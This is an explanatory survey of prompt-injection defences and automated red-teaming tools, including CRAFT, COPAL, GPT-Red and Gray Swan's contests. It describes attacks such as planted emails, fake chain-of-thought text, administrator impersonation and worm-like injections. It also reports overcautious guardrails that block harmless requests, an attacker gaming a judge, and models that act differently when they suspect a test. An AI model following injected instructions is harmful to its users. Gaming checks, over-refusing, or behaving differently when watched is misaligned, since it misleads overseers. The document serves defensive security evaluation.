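The attacker in this study also had little reason to look for such disguises, because it was trying to raise a score that counted only exact copies. A fairer test would decode each reply in several ways before searching it for the secrets, or have the attacker's own program try to reconstruct them.

Several weak defences together worked much better than any of them did alone, which qualifies the paper's claim that every defence relying on the model broke. When the team removed the output filter from the full combination of defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was too low for any reply to have contained a complete secret.

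An output filter suits a short list of fixed secrets, although a company can usually keep those out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues also recommend. It is less suitable for the help-desk assistant's tickets, because it would have to determine which sentences from thousands of tickets this employee may see. A program that can determine this can refuse the lookup in the first place.

### Defences that restrict actions

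Refusing the lookup is a safeguard outside the model, of the kind David C recommends. Nasr and colleagues left out one group of these safeguards, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. The attack could not have succeeded on most of their chosen cases, because the planted text had no influence on the plan. They add that such designs suit only some tasks. An agent cannot plan everything in advance if the user asks it to do whatever an email says.

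CaMeL, one design of this kind, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks that origin before a tool may use the data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. Progent instead checks every tool call against written rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. Its developers reported that it reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

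Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of these figures come from static tests, as did the early figures for the twelve broken defences. Progent's developers had also tried some adaptive attacks, aimed at the language model that updates Progent's rules, which is the part easiest to manipulate. Narisetty and colleagues repeated and extended this work with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent reduced the fixed attacks' average success rate over three runs from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack that the team wrote with knowledge of the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time.

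An adaptive attack that does worse than the fixed ones is a weak test of a defence. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single template by hand and did not run the kind of long search that defeated MELON. A small model may also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions because it is not capable enough. The researchers call the result one small data point, which is consistent with fixed rules outside the model being harder to defeat than detectors but does not prove it.

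These defences should hold up better because an attacker can reword a text until a classifier accepts it, but cannot change a rule enforced outside the model that way. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules permit, or corrupt the information the rules depend on. Narisetty and colleagues consider the second route neglected. Most designs trust whatever the user types. If an employee copies a paragraph from a supplier's email into the chat box, the program will treat the supplier's words as the employee's own, and a rule based on the source of the text will allow a ticket lookup. A test of the help-desk assistant should therefore include attacks in pasted text.

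## CRAFT: testing an agent against its own policy

A program can refuse a ticket lookup only if someone has decided who may see which tickets. A tester needs the same decision to recognise a failure. Some testing tools therefore start from the organisation's written rules, and a buyer may hear that such a tool "understands" guardrails. The word can refer to at least four abilities. Suppose the help-desk assistant answers a request with "Sorry, I can't help with that":

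- The tool may be able to tell whether a guardrail blocked the request, and which one. The same sentence could come from the input filter, from the model's own refusal or from a database that failed to respond.
- It may use the refusal as feedback and reword the request.
- It may know the written policy behind the guardrail, and therefore whether the assistant should have refused.
- It may find harmless requests that the guardrail wrongly blocks.

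A tool can have one of these abilities without the others. The search program that Nasr and colleagues ran against filters used each filter's verdict and confidence score but needed no information about the filter's purpose, so it would have worked the same way on a filter that blocked messages about an unrelated topic.

Reading a filter's log is not enough to identify which layer left a request unanswered. One of the safeguards in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) is just a prompt that primes the model to refuse. It blocked nothing itself, but with it in place 39 of 100 harmless requests went unanswered, compared with 8 with no safeguards. A tester with access to the application can switch off one layer at a time and resend the request, while an outsider has to guess from the wording and timing of the replies.

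### A customer who wants an exception

CRAFT, the tool in IBM's *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), tests customer-service agents that must follow a company's rules. The attacker is a customer who wants something the rules do not allow, such as a refund they are not owed. As with a leaked help-desk ticket, granting the request is a failure only because the policy forbids it.

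CRAFT builds on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and talks to the agent under test, such as an airline's or a shop's service agent. The simulated customer is normally cooperative. CRAFT replaces it with a team of AI agents that simulate hostile tactics, plan a deception and probe edge cases. They tailor their persuasion to the rules the tested agent must follow, which generic jailbreaks don't take into account.

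IBM also released τ-break, a set of τ-bench tasks adapted for security testing. It adds new ground-truth labels and more shop policies designed to create opportunities for violations. The labels determine whether an attack succeeded independently of the attacker, so if CRAFT misreads a rule, it wastes an attempt but does not produce a false finding.

CRAFT outperformed three conventional approaches: emotional manipulation, coercion and DAN prompts, which tell the model to play a character without rules. This fits the idea that knowing the policy helps an attacker. However, unlike a DAN prompt, CRAFT also plans its side of the conversation, so this comparison alone does not show how much of its advantage comes from the policy and how much from the planning. Several simple defences gave the agents some protection, but not enough.

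The example runs in IBM's instructions use GPT-4o as both agent and customer. The code is public, so a company can repeat the test on a current model. It would still have to write tasks and labels for its own policy.

### From a refund rule to a verdict

Take a shop with the rule "No refunds after 30 days". A tester could turn it into a test as follows.

1. Settle what the rule means. The 30 days could run from the order or from the delivery, and day 30 itself could fall on either side. Say that they run from delivery and that day 30 still qualifies.
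2. Break the rule into parts. It applies when a customer asks for a refund more than 30 days after delivery, it concerns the refund, and it forbids it.
3. Choose cases on both sides of the limit, such as one kettle delivered 45 days ago and another delivered 30 days ago.
4. Add pressure. A generic jailbreak would tell the agent to ignore its rules. An attacker who knows the policy concentrates on the delivery date, perhaps by claiming that the parcel arrived three weeks late.
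5. Write down the correct outcome before running the test. For the older kettle, the agent must decline and must not issue or promise a refund. For the newer one, it must grant the refund.
6. Compare the outcome with what the agent did. A refund for the older kettle in the shop's records is a successful attack, and a refusal for the newer one is a wrongful block. If the agent only promises a refund, a judge has to read the reply.

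If the attack works because the agent takes the date from the customer instead of the order record, the tester has also found the enabling condition, which AHA's concepts are meant to name.

Real requests often involve several rules. Suppose the shop also exchanges faulty goods at any time, and the customer with the 45-day-old kettle says it is broken and asks for a refund or a replacement. The agent should refuse the refund but offer the exchange, so refusing the whole request is now a mistake.

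Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, built COPAL, a tool that generates such requests. It breaks each rule into the same three parts as step 2, looks for rules that could apply to the same request, and writes a "handling contract" listing what the reply must provide and avoid. The team tested nine models on 900 requests to chatbots for 30 invented companies. The models made mistakes on 33.1% of requests overall, from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the team tested five of the models on the same rules one at a time, the error rates were only 2.4% to 4.2%.

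COPAL picks difficult combinations of policies, so these are not error rates for ordinary traffic. Still, 47.6% of 1,000 human-labelled cases from deployed chatbots involved more than one policy, and these cases were about three times as likely to go wrong as the others.

The contract also makes the verdict more reliable. The team had people label 200 replies, then gave the same judge, Gemini 3 Flash, either the contract or the company's full policy. The published percentages imply that 115 replies were faulty and that the judge caught 80 of them with the contract but only 30 with the full policy. With the contract, it wrongly flagged four of the 85 correct replies. If these error rates hold for the main test, correcting for them puts the real share of mistakes closer to 44% than to 33%.

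### Giskard's requirements

Giskard, one of the scanners in the Fujitsu study, can derive its standard from a short description of the application. In the version that Brokman and colleagues tested, most of the attacks written by a language model had a list of requirements. Some lists were fixed in advance, and a second model wrote the others. The attacker model used the requirements to tailor its prompts, and the judge used them to assess the replies. If the shop's description included the refund rule, the second model might require that the chatbot never promise a refund for goods delivered more than 30 days ago. The attacker model would then try to get the chatbot to promise such a refund, and the judge would check whether it had.

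Giskard's *LLM Vulnerabilities*, part of the documentation for that version, defends using a model as judge on the grounds that checking a text against requirements is generally easier than writing one that meets them. That is plausible, but it does not help when a requirement is wrong. In one test by Brokman and colleagues, the description said that the assistant worked without any external mechanisms, but the second model still required a way for users to report problems. When the assistant properly refused to help someone hack a school's computers, the judge marked the refusal as a failure because of this requirement.

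A missing requirement is harder to notice, because the attacker model does not test it and the judge does not check for it. Giskard's instructions for version 3, which replaces the scan that Brokman and colleagues tested, include an example scan of a target described as "A customer support chatbot for an e-commerce platform." The description does not mention refunds, so any refund rule that a model generated from it would be a guess. A company should put its actual rules into the description and check any requirements that the tool generates from them.

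### Why stopping attacks is not enough

In *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails marked every prompt as malicious, while LLM Guard marked every prompt as harmless. The first two products would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only successful attacks.

The problem is less obvious when a filter seems accurate. Suppose the help-desk assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate requests, so it blocks 95 attacks and 198 of the 9,900 legitimate requests. Only about a third of its 293 blocks are correct.

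In general, if m is the malicious share of requests, c the share of attacks that the filter catches, and w the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks, the share of blocks that are right is

m·c / (m·c + (1 − m)·w).

The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on how common malicious requests are. On a test set that is half malicious, 98% of this filter's blocks would be correct. If only ten of the 10,000 requests were malicious, under 5% would be. With 100 malicious requests, most blocks would be correct only if the filter blocked less than 1% of legitimate requests.

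A company might accept 198 wrongful blocks if an employee could reword each blocked request in a few seconds and each attack could expose private tickets. It would judge the same filter differently if the blocks turned away paying customers. Artificial Analysis, which produced a guardrail benchmark with NVIDIA, argues that a good benchmark must measure missed attacks, false alarms, delay and cost together.

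### Measurements of wrongful blocking

Studies have measured wrongful blocking with very different prompts. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) used general instructions and OR-Bench, a collection meant to provoke wrongful refusals. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used harmless prompts containing one to three words typical of prompt injections. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) used XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* counted every harmless prompt that got no answer, whether a filter blocked it or the model refused.

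| Study | Guardrail | Harmless prompts | Blocked or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HE-Guardrail* | JBShield | 1,805, general and OR-Bench | 0.06% |
| *HE-Guardrail* | GradSafe | The same 1,805 | 0.17% |
| *HE-Guardrail* | Llama Guard | The same 1,805 | 1.83% |
| *Safety Reconstructed* | Granite | 113 with one suspicious word | 1.77% |
| *Safety Reconstructed* | Granite | 113 with three suspicious words | 10.62% |
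| *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* | Arbiter | 250 from XSTest | 4.80% |
| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | A guard model | 100 matched to harmful prompts | 26% |
| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | The same guard model | 400 from OR-Bench | 35% |

The last two figures include the target model's own refusals, which were 8% and 16% without a guardrail, so the guard model added 18 and 19 percentage points. On OR-Bench alone, Llama Guard blocked 2.2%, so even results from the same collection can differ widely depending on the guardrail and the sample.

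The same guardrail can also be too strict on one set of prompts and lenient on another. ShieldGemma blocked no harmless prompts in *Safety Reconstructed*. But *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guard models, found that the ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked harmless content much more often than they missed harmful content. A guardrail that rarely blocks harmless prompts may also miss attacks. JBShield blocked only one of the 1,805 harmless prompts, but it stopped fewer attacks than Llama Guard.

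Wrongful blocks accumulate when a company combines safeguards. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, 56 of the 100 matched prompts got no answer under at least one of six safeguards, not counting the guard model. An attack-only test would show the benefit of adding layers but not the added wrongful blocks.

### Searching for requests that should have passed

*ORFuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses fuzzing to look for wrongful refusals instead of jailbreaks. Like GPTFuzzer, it chooses seeds with a tree search and has a language model rewrite them. It spreads the search across eight categories of sensitive subjects, and another model revises the rewriting instructions based on earlier results. The judge has to decide both whether the request is harmless and whether the target refused it.

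On average, 6.98% of the tests that ORFuzz generated exposed a confirmed wrongful refusal, more than twice the rate of the best existing methods. The team also collected 1,855 tests that triggered wrongful refusals in many models. Ten models wrongly refused an average of 63.56% of them, but the team had selected the tests because they provoke refusals, so the figure does not measure how often models wrongly refuse ordinary requests.

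Before building the tool, Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked 20 people to judge samples from existing test sets. The participants judged about half of the OR-Bench prompts harmful, although the test set treats them as harmless. They split evenly over a request for help making a convincing copy of a university degree as a prop. Studies that use OR-Bench may therefore count some blocks as wrongful that many people would want.

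A written policy can settle some of these disagreements. ORFuzz looks only for refusals on safety grounds, so it would not look for a shop agent that refuses a valid refund. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues) tests compliance with company rules, using 5,920 queries across eight industries that cover both what a company allows and what it forbids. A chatbot can also fail COPAL's contracts in two ways, by withholding permitted information or by revealing forbidden information. Liu, Hu and colleagues found that chatbots usually satisfied one side of the contract and failed the other, for example by withholding both kinds of information.

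### Evidence that a tool understands a policy

Refund policies are common, so a language model can write sensible refund tests without using the shop's own policy. Changing the policy is one way to check whether the tool uses it. If only the refund limit changes, from 30 days to 60, the tool should move its tests from days 30 and 31 to days 60 and 61. It should also stop counting a refund on day 45 as a failure. A tool that relies on general knowledge of shops may keep the same tests and verdicts. An odd rule, such as refunds only for even-numbered orders, is a harder test because the tool cannot guess it.

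Testers can also run the same attacker with and without the relevant information, as Nasr and colleagues did with MELON. For a tool like CRAFT, this would mean withholding the policy while keeping the same models, planning and number of attempts.

COPAL's experiments show that a model needs more than the policy text to test an agent well. Liu, Hu and colleagues compared four versions of the tool, each of which produced 12 requests per company for two target models. When the generator had only the policy text, the targets made mistakes on 4.0% of requests. Breaking the rules into parts raised this to 7.5%, and choosing combinations of rules raised it to 10.7%. The largest increase, to 31.9%, came from telling the generator which kind of mistake to provoke, such as giving out information before checking the customer's identity. Much of COPAL's success therefore comes from its developers' list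 of typical mistakes rather than the model's own understanding of the policy.

Guardrails can also react to superficial features. Granite's false alarms rose sixfold when harmless prompts contained three suspicious words instead of one. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tests whether defences refuse harmless inputs because of particular words or the position of a text. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models. The best classified 85.3% of prompts correctly, but all ten did worse on new prompts than on those from public benchmarks. A testing tool could have the same weakness, and a benchmark of familiar policies would not expose it.

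Vendors' claims are often less specific than these experiments. Help Net Security's *Novee introduces autonomous AI red teaming to hunt LLM vulnerabilities* (2026) covers a product from Novee, which says its systems can "think like real attackers". Novee says the product finds flaws that manual testing and static scanners often miss, but the announcement gives no success rates, error rates or comparisons. It does mention a serious flaw that Novee's researchers found in Cursor, which is evidence of their skill but doesn't show whether the product can work from a customer's policy.

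SPLX, another vendor, lets customers add their own policies. When a customer starts a test for a policy, the platform selects the probes mapped to it. This saves work and can improve coverage, but the tool can match probes to a policy without determining what the policy allows.

Independent evidence about the products that defend models is also hard to get. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) identified 13 security products but could evaluate only seven, because owners of proprietary products did not take part.

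Neither Novee's announcement nor Giskard's explanation of its scanner reports a test in which the policy changes. A buyer can run such a test during a trial by giving the tool the 30-day rule, changing it to 60 days, and comparing the two sets of tests and verdicts.

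## GPT-Red: an attacker trained against the models it tests

CRAFT gives an ordinary language model its target's policy and a plan, but does not change the model. OpenAI instead trains its attacker models by reinforcement learning, as Nasr and colleagues did. Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker separately for each test case, whereas OpenAI trains one attacker on a wide range of tasks, so it already has some skill before it is used on a new target.

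### The attacker for the Atlas browser

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. Its agent can open pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's December 2025 post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* describes an attacker model that searches for prompt injections this agent will follow.

Most earlier automated tests looked for simple failures, such as a model printing a certain phrase or making one wrong tool call. The Atlas attacker pursues goals that can take the agent tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, it put an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

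Long tasks are hard to learn from because the attacker gets feedback on whether it succeeded only at the end, and most attempts fail. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can work with such rare and late rewards. The company also gave the attacker a simulator for testing draft attacks. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the draft, then returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times before committing to an attack.

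OpenAI does not show this reasoning to outside users. An outsider whose attack fails may see only that the agent carried on, whereas the reasoning can show whether the agent recognised the attack at once or nearly followed it. Access to the reasoning helps OpenAI find flaws before criminals do, but the attacker's success rate would therefore overstate what an outsider could achieve with the same effort.

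OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The post gives no success rates before or after this training.

### Attackers and defenders that train together

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the idea to many kinds of agent. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, and OpenAI's shorter post, *GPT-Red* (2026), summarises the results. Milad Nasr, first author on *The Attacker Moves Second*, also worked on GPT-Red.

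GPT-Red learns by self-play, which means that the attacker and its targets, called defenders, train at the same time. With the help-desk assistant as the defender, one round would go like this:

1. The training program picks a defender and a task. Here, an employee has asked how to clear a paper jam.
2. It picks a place where an attacker could plausibly write, such as a page of the supplier's manual, and a goal, such as sending a colleague's ticket to an outside address.
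3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and edits the text. It repeats this within a limited number of queries, then submits one final version.
4. Rules and language models check that the attack is valid, for example that it has the format the tool would normally return. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack and lets the defender continue its task.
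6. It scores both sides and updates both models.

GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack is valid and achieves the goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task. Wallace and colleagues give no exact formula, but in outline the rewards are:

| What the assistant does | GPT-Red | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the ticket to the outside address | Rewarded | Not rewarded |
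| Stops work because the manual looks suspicious | Not rewarded | Not rewarded |
| Ignores the instruction and explains how to clear the jam | Not rewarded | Rewarded |

If the defender were rewarded only for resisting attacks, it could succeed by refusing every request. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 2026), which covers a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH, notes that agents hardened by standard methods can learn to quit whenever data looks suspicious. The defender is also rewarded for finishing the task, which removes this shortcut, at least on the kinds of task used in training. OpenAI tested the resulting production model for excessive refusals and lost abilities and reports no harm, but its post gives no figures for these tests.

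As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. Wallace and colleagues saw its success rate dip each time the defenders adapted. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and worse against others. Training against only one defender often produced an attacker that used a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers used many defenders with different strengths.

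GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 series model. During training it could change only one tool result or a few unprivileged files, as a real attacker might. But it sometimes had access to the defender's full record and the probabilities the defender assigned to its words, which most outsiders would not have.

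Attackers trained this way can also exploit the judge. In one of the training tasks, the system prompt banned emoji and other symbols, and a program checked the replies. An attacker model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted the reply as a violation. As with the attack on StruQ, this result is weak evidence about the defender's security.

### How OpenAI counted the human testers' 13%

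OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. The scenarios come from a contest held in late 2025 on the Arena, a website where the security company Gray Swan offers prizes for attacks on AI models. OpenAI ran GPT-Red on its own copy of the contest and had not used these scenarios in training.

Neither the post nor the paper explains exactly how the company calculated the 13%. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios that each contained a human-written attack, had GPT-Red replace each attack with a new one, and compared average success rates. The 13% is therefore probably the share of the human-written attacks that worked on GPT-5.1. It does not appear to be the share of scenarios that at least one participant could break, which might be much higher, as it was in the contest Nasr and colleagues ran.

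The human attackers also had to divide their attention. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026), the contest covered 13 models and 37 forbidden behaviours over two weeks. Participants could see how the agents responded before submitting an attack, but they may have written some attacks with a model other than GPT-5.1 in mind, while GPT-Red could practise on GPT-5.1 itself.

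GPT-5.5 is a better comparison for judging what the training added. It did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack without trying it on GPT-5.1. It did much better when it could test its drafts on GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red did better still under the same conditions. Part of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes from testing attacks repeatedly on the target, which a model without its training can also do. Wallace and colleagues add that the result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than people, who may find kinds of attack that it does not.

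### Tests on a vending machine and a coding agent

Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of Vendy, a simulation to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth at least $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine.

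The successful attack used false details to appear to come from a trusted administrator. As with the help-desk assistant's ticket fault, the agent accepted a claim of authority made in text. An ordinary program that checked the sender's account before changing a price would probably have stopped this attack, however GPT-Red worded it. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested in July.

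The second test used the command-line version of Codex, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. The attacker tried to make the agent leak data in ten tasks, which it could attempt in any order, applying lessons from one to the next. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 three times each. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept succeeding. This suggests that training helps most with harder targets, although ten tasks on one small model are limited evidence.

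GPT-Red later found injections that spread like a computer worm. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in September that simulated agents had copied an injection into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. The company saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models to resist such attacks. Outside commentators also recommend limiting which agents can write and send things.

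### GPT-5.6's failure rates

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released that July. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on the new model. The first figure comes from OpenAI's post and the others from Wallace and colleagues.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Type of injection | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| New attempts by GPT-Red in environments kept out of training | Direct | 0.05% |
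| New attempts by GPT-Red in the copy of the 2025 contest | Indirect | Under 4% |
| Stored attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Direct | 4.1% |
| Stored human attacks from the 2025 contest | Indirect | 0% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task kept out of training | Indirect | 11% to under 50% |

The 0.05% figure covers only direct injections from the attacker whose attacks GPT-5.6 trained on. Indirect injections may be harder to resist. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a Gray Swan contest with almost 2,000 participants and 22 models, in which indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%.

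The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6. This is probably the result in the second row. The 3.8% is an average over attempts, while the 84% for GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

If every attempt had an independent 3.8% chance, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 18 attempts. The real chance of success probably rises more slowly with repeated attempts, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5. Wallace and colleagues point out that their test left out the safeguards around the model, so real attackers should succeed less often.

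The last row gives a better idea of how GPT-5.6 handles attacks unlike those it trained on. The team ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also excluded some sets of tasks and all agentic coding from training. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on GPT-5 and less than 23% of the time on GPT-5.6. The improvement extends beyond the training examples, but a substantial share of strong attacks still succeeds. Some of the recorded failures may be errors by the judges, since the team says mislabelled and ambiguous cases can prevent any model from scoring perfectly.

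The 0% success rate for stored human attacks comes from a static test, which used attacks that people wrote for models from 2025. The one apparent success was a mistake by the judge.

OpenAI also claims that, on its hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. The post gives neither failure rate, so the fall could be from 60% to 10% or from 0.3% to 0.05%. It also doesn't name the earlier model, which The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5.

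### Weaknesses that one attacker can leave behind

Almost all of these figures come from OpenAI, which keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals cannot use it. That is a sensible precaution, but it means that nobody outside the company can repeat the tests with GPT-Red, and a security team cannot run it on its own help-desk assistant.

Training against a strong attacker does not guarantee a strong defence either. In the study that Help Net Security covers, the researchers attacked the small model Qwen3-4B with two tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. They retrained one copy of the model on PISmith's successful attacks and another on RL-Hammer's, then tested both copies with three attacks they had not used in the retraining.

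| Tool that supplied the training attacks | Tasks it broke | Working attacks | Highest success rate of an unseen attack after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% of 560 | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% of 560 | 4,282 | 27.5% |

The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The last column shows 19 successes compared with 11 on the same 40 tasks. Chance could explain much of that difference, but the same pattern appeared in three of the study's four setups. The researchers believe the tools kept rewording the same few tricks, so the model learned to resist those and little else.

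OpenAI uses many defenders to try to prevent this. Wallace and colleagues found that attacks developed against one of nine defenders often failed against the others, which suggests some variety. But they judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks within a single task by reading examples rather than measuring it.

GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks that use images and attacks that develop over a conversation. Attacks that develop over a conversation can succeed much more often than single messages. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate against GPT-5.4 was 2.7% for single messages and 24.7% for conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 3.6% and 16.2%.

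Some of this increase comes from having more attempts. Cisco's conversations averaged 4.8 messages. If each message succeeded independently at the single-message rate, attacks would succeed in about 12% of conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 16% of those with Opus 4.6. Extra attempts could explain the whole increase for Opus 4.6 but only part of it for GPT-5.4, where building up an attack over several messages seems to have helped. Cisco sells AI security products. It did not test GPT-5.6.

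OpenAI does not plan to replace its human testers. It combines their work with GPT-Red's, for example by giving the model an attack that a person has found and asking for variations. MIT Technology Review quotes Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, as saying that the model is extremely persistent in finding the most effective version of an attack.

### Who discovered the fake chain of thought

OpenAI's main example of a new attack is the "fake chain of thought". The attacker plants text that resembles the target's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes for itself as it works through a problem. The target may then treat the planted text as a conclusion it has already reached. Wallace and colleagues report that the attack succeeded 94.8% of the time on GPT-5.1, compared with the 4.1% in the table for GPT-5.6.

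After MIT Technology Review published its article, researchers unconnected with OpenAI told the magazine that they had developed a very similar attack around the same time. The attack was part of their winning entry in a contest OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find flaws in its open model gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the researchers first wrote about theirs, and updated the paper to acknowledge their work.

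GPT-Red may have found the attack by itself, as OpenAI says, but the other team found much the same attack without it. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the paper's lead authors, told the magazine that training a comparable attacker would not be trivial for anyone else. But people can find some of the same attacks without training one, so OpenAI cannot assume it will always find them first.

### Gray Swan's outside tests

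Gray Swan's results offer a partial check on OpenAI's figures. Carnegie Mellon University professors Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter founded the company in 2023. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, the company uses the attacks that people write on the Arena to train Shade, an AI agent that continuously attacks a system in different ways. Anthropic reported results from Shade in earlier system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks.

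The summer 2026 figures for Claude Opus 5 instead come from Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that the benchmark used 1,130 attacks, with duplicates removed, in 28 scenarios. A single attempt on Opus 5 had a 0.2% chance of success. The table gives the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts.

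| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

If the attempts were independent, the average one must have had at least about a 1.5% chance of success for GPT-5.6 Sol to reach 20%. That is consistent with OpenAI's rate of under 4% for indirect injections, but about 30 times the 0.05% rate for GPT-Red's direct injections. A company whose agent reads outside documents should therefore not rely on the 0.05% figure.

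The benchmark appears to be a fixed collection of attacks, so 15 attempts would mean 15 stored attacks, and an adaptive attacker might do better. In a separate browser test by Anthropic, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.70% of the time without extra safeguards. None succeeded in 129 scenarios when Anthropic added checks on what the model read and what it was about to do.

Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in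 real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured resistance to attacks could be higher than its resistance in real use.

In December, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models from many developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 prompt injections 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from NVIDIA. The rates for Anthropic's models were slightly higher than Gemini's.

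Gray Swan (2026) says in a press release that it funds these public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It also sells private tests to several of the companies it ranks, and Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The company therefore has interests of its own, but it did not build the models, and others can examine the results it publishes.

### The contest of October 2026

In October, Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. The organisers planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November, so participants could not prepare for all of them.

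Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the contest targeted production agents and calls it the most realistic of its kind. Kahn reports that models on the public Arena also keep their guardrails. Success rates from such a contest would therefore be closer to a real attacker's than those from OpenAI's tests without surrounding safeguards, though they would still depend on who took part and how many attempts each person made.

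When the Arena opened in 2024, skilled attackers could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day, Fredrikson told Kahn. The top participant then was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract more participants. It also has a commercial reason to attract them, because Shade learns from their attacks.
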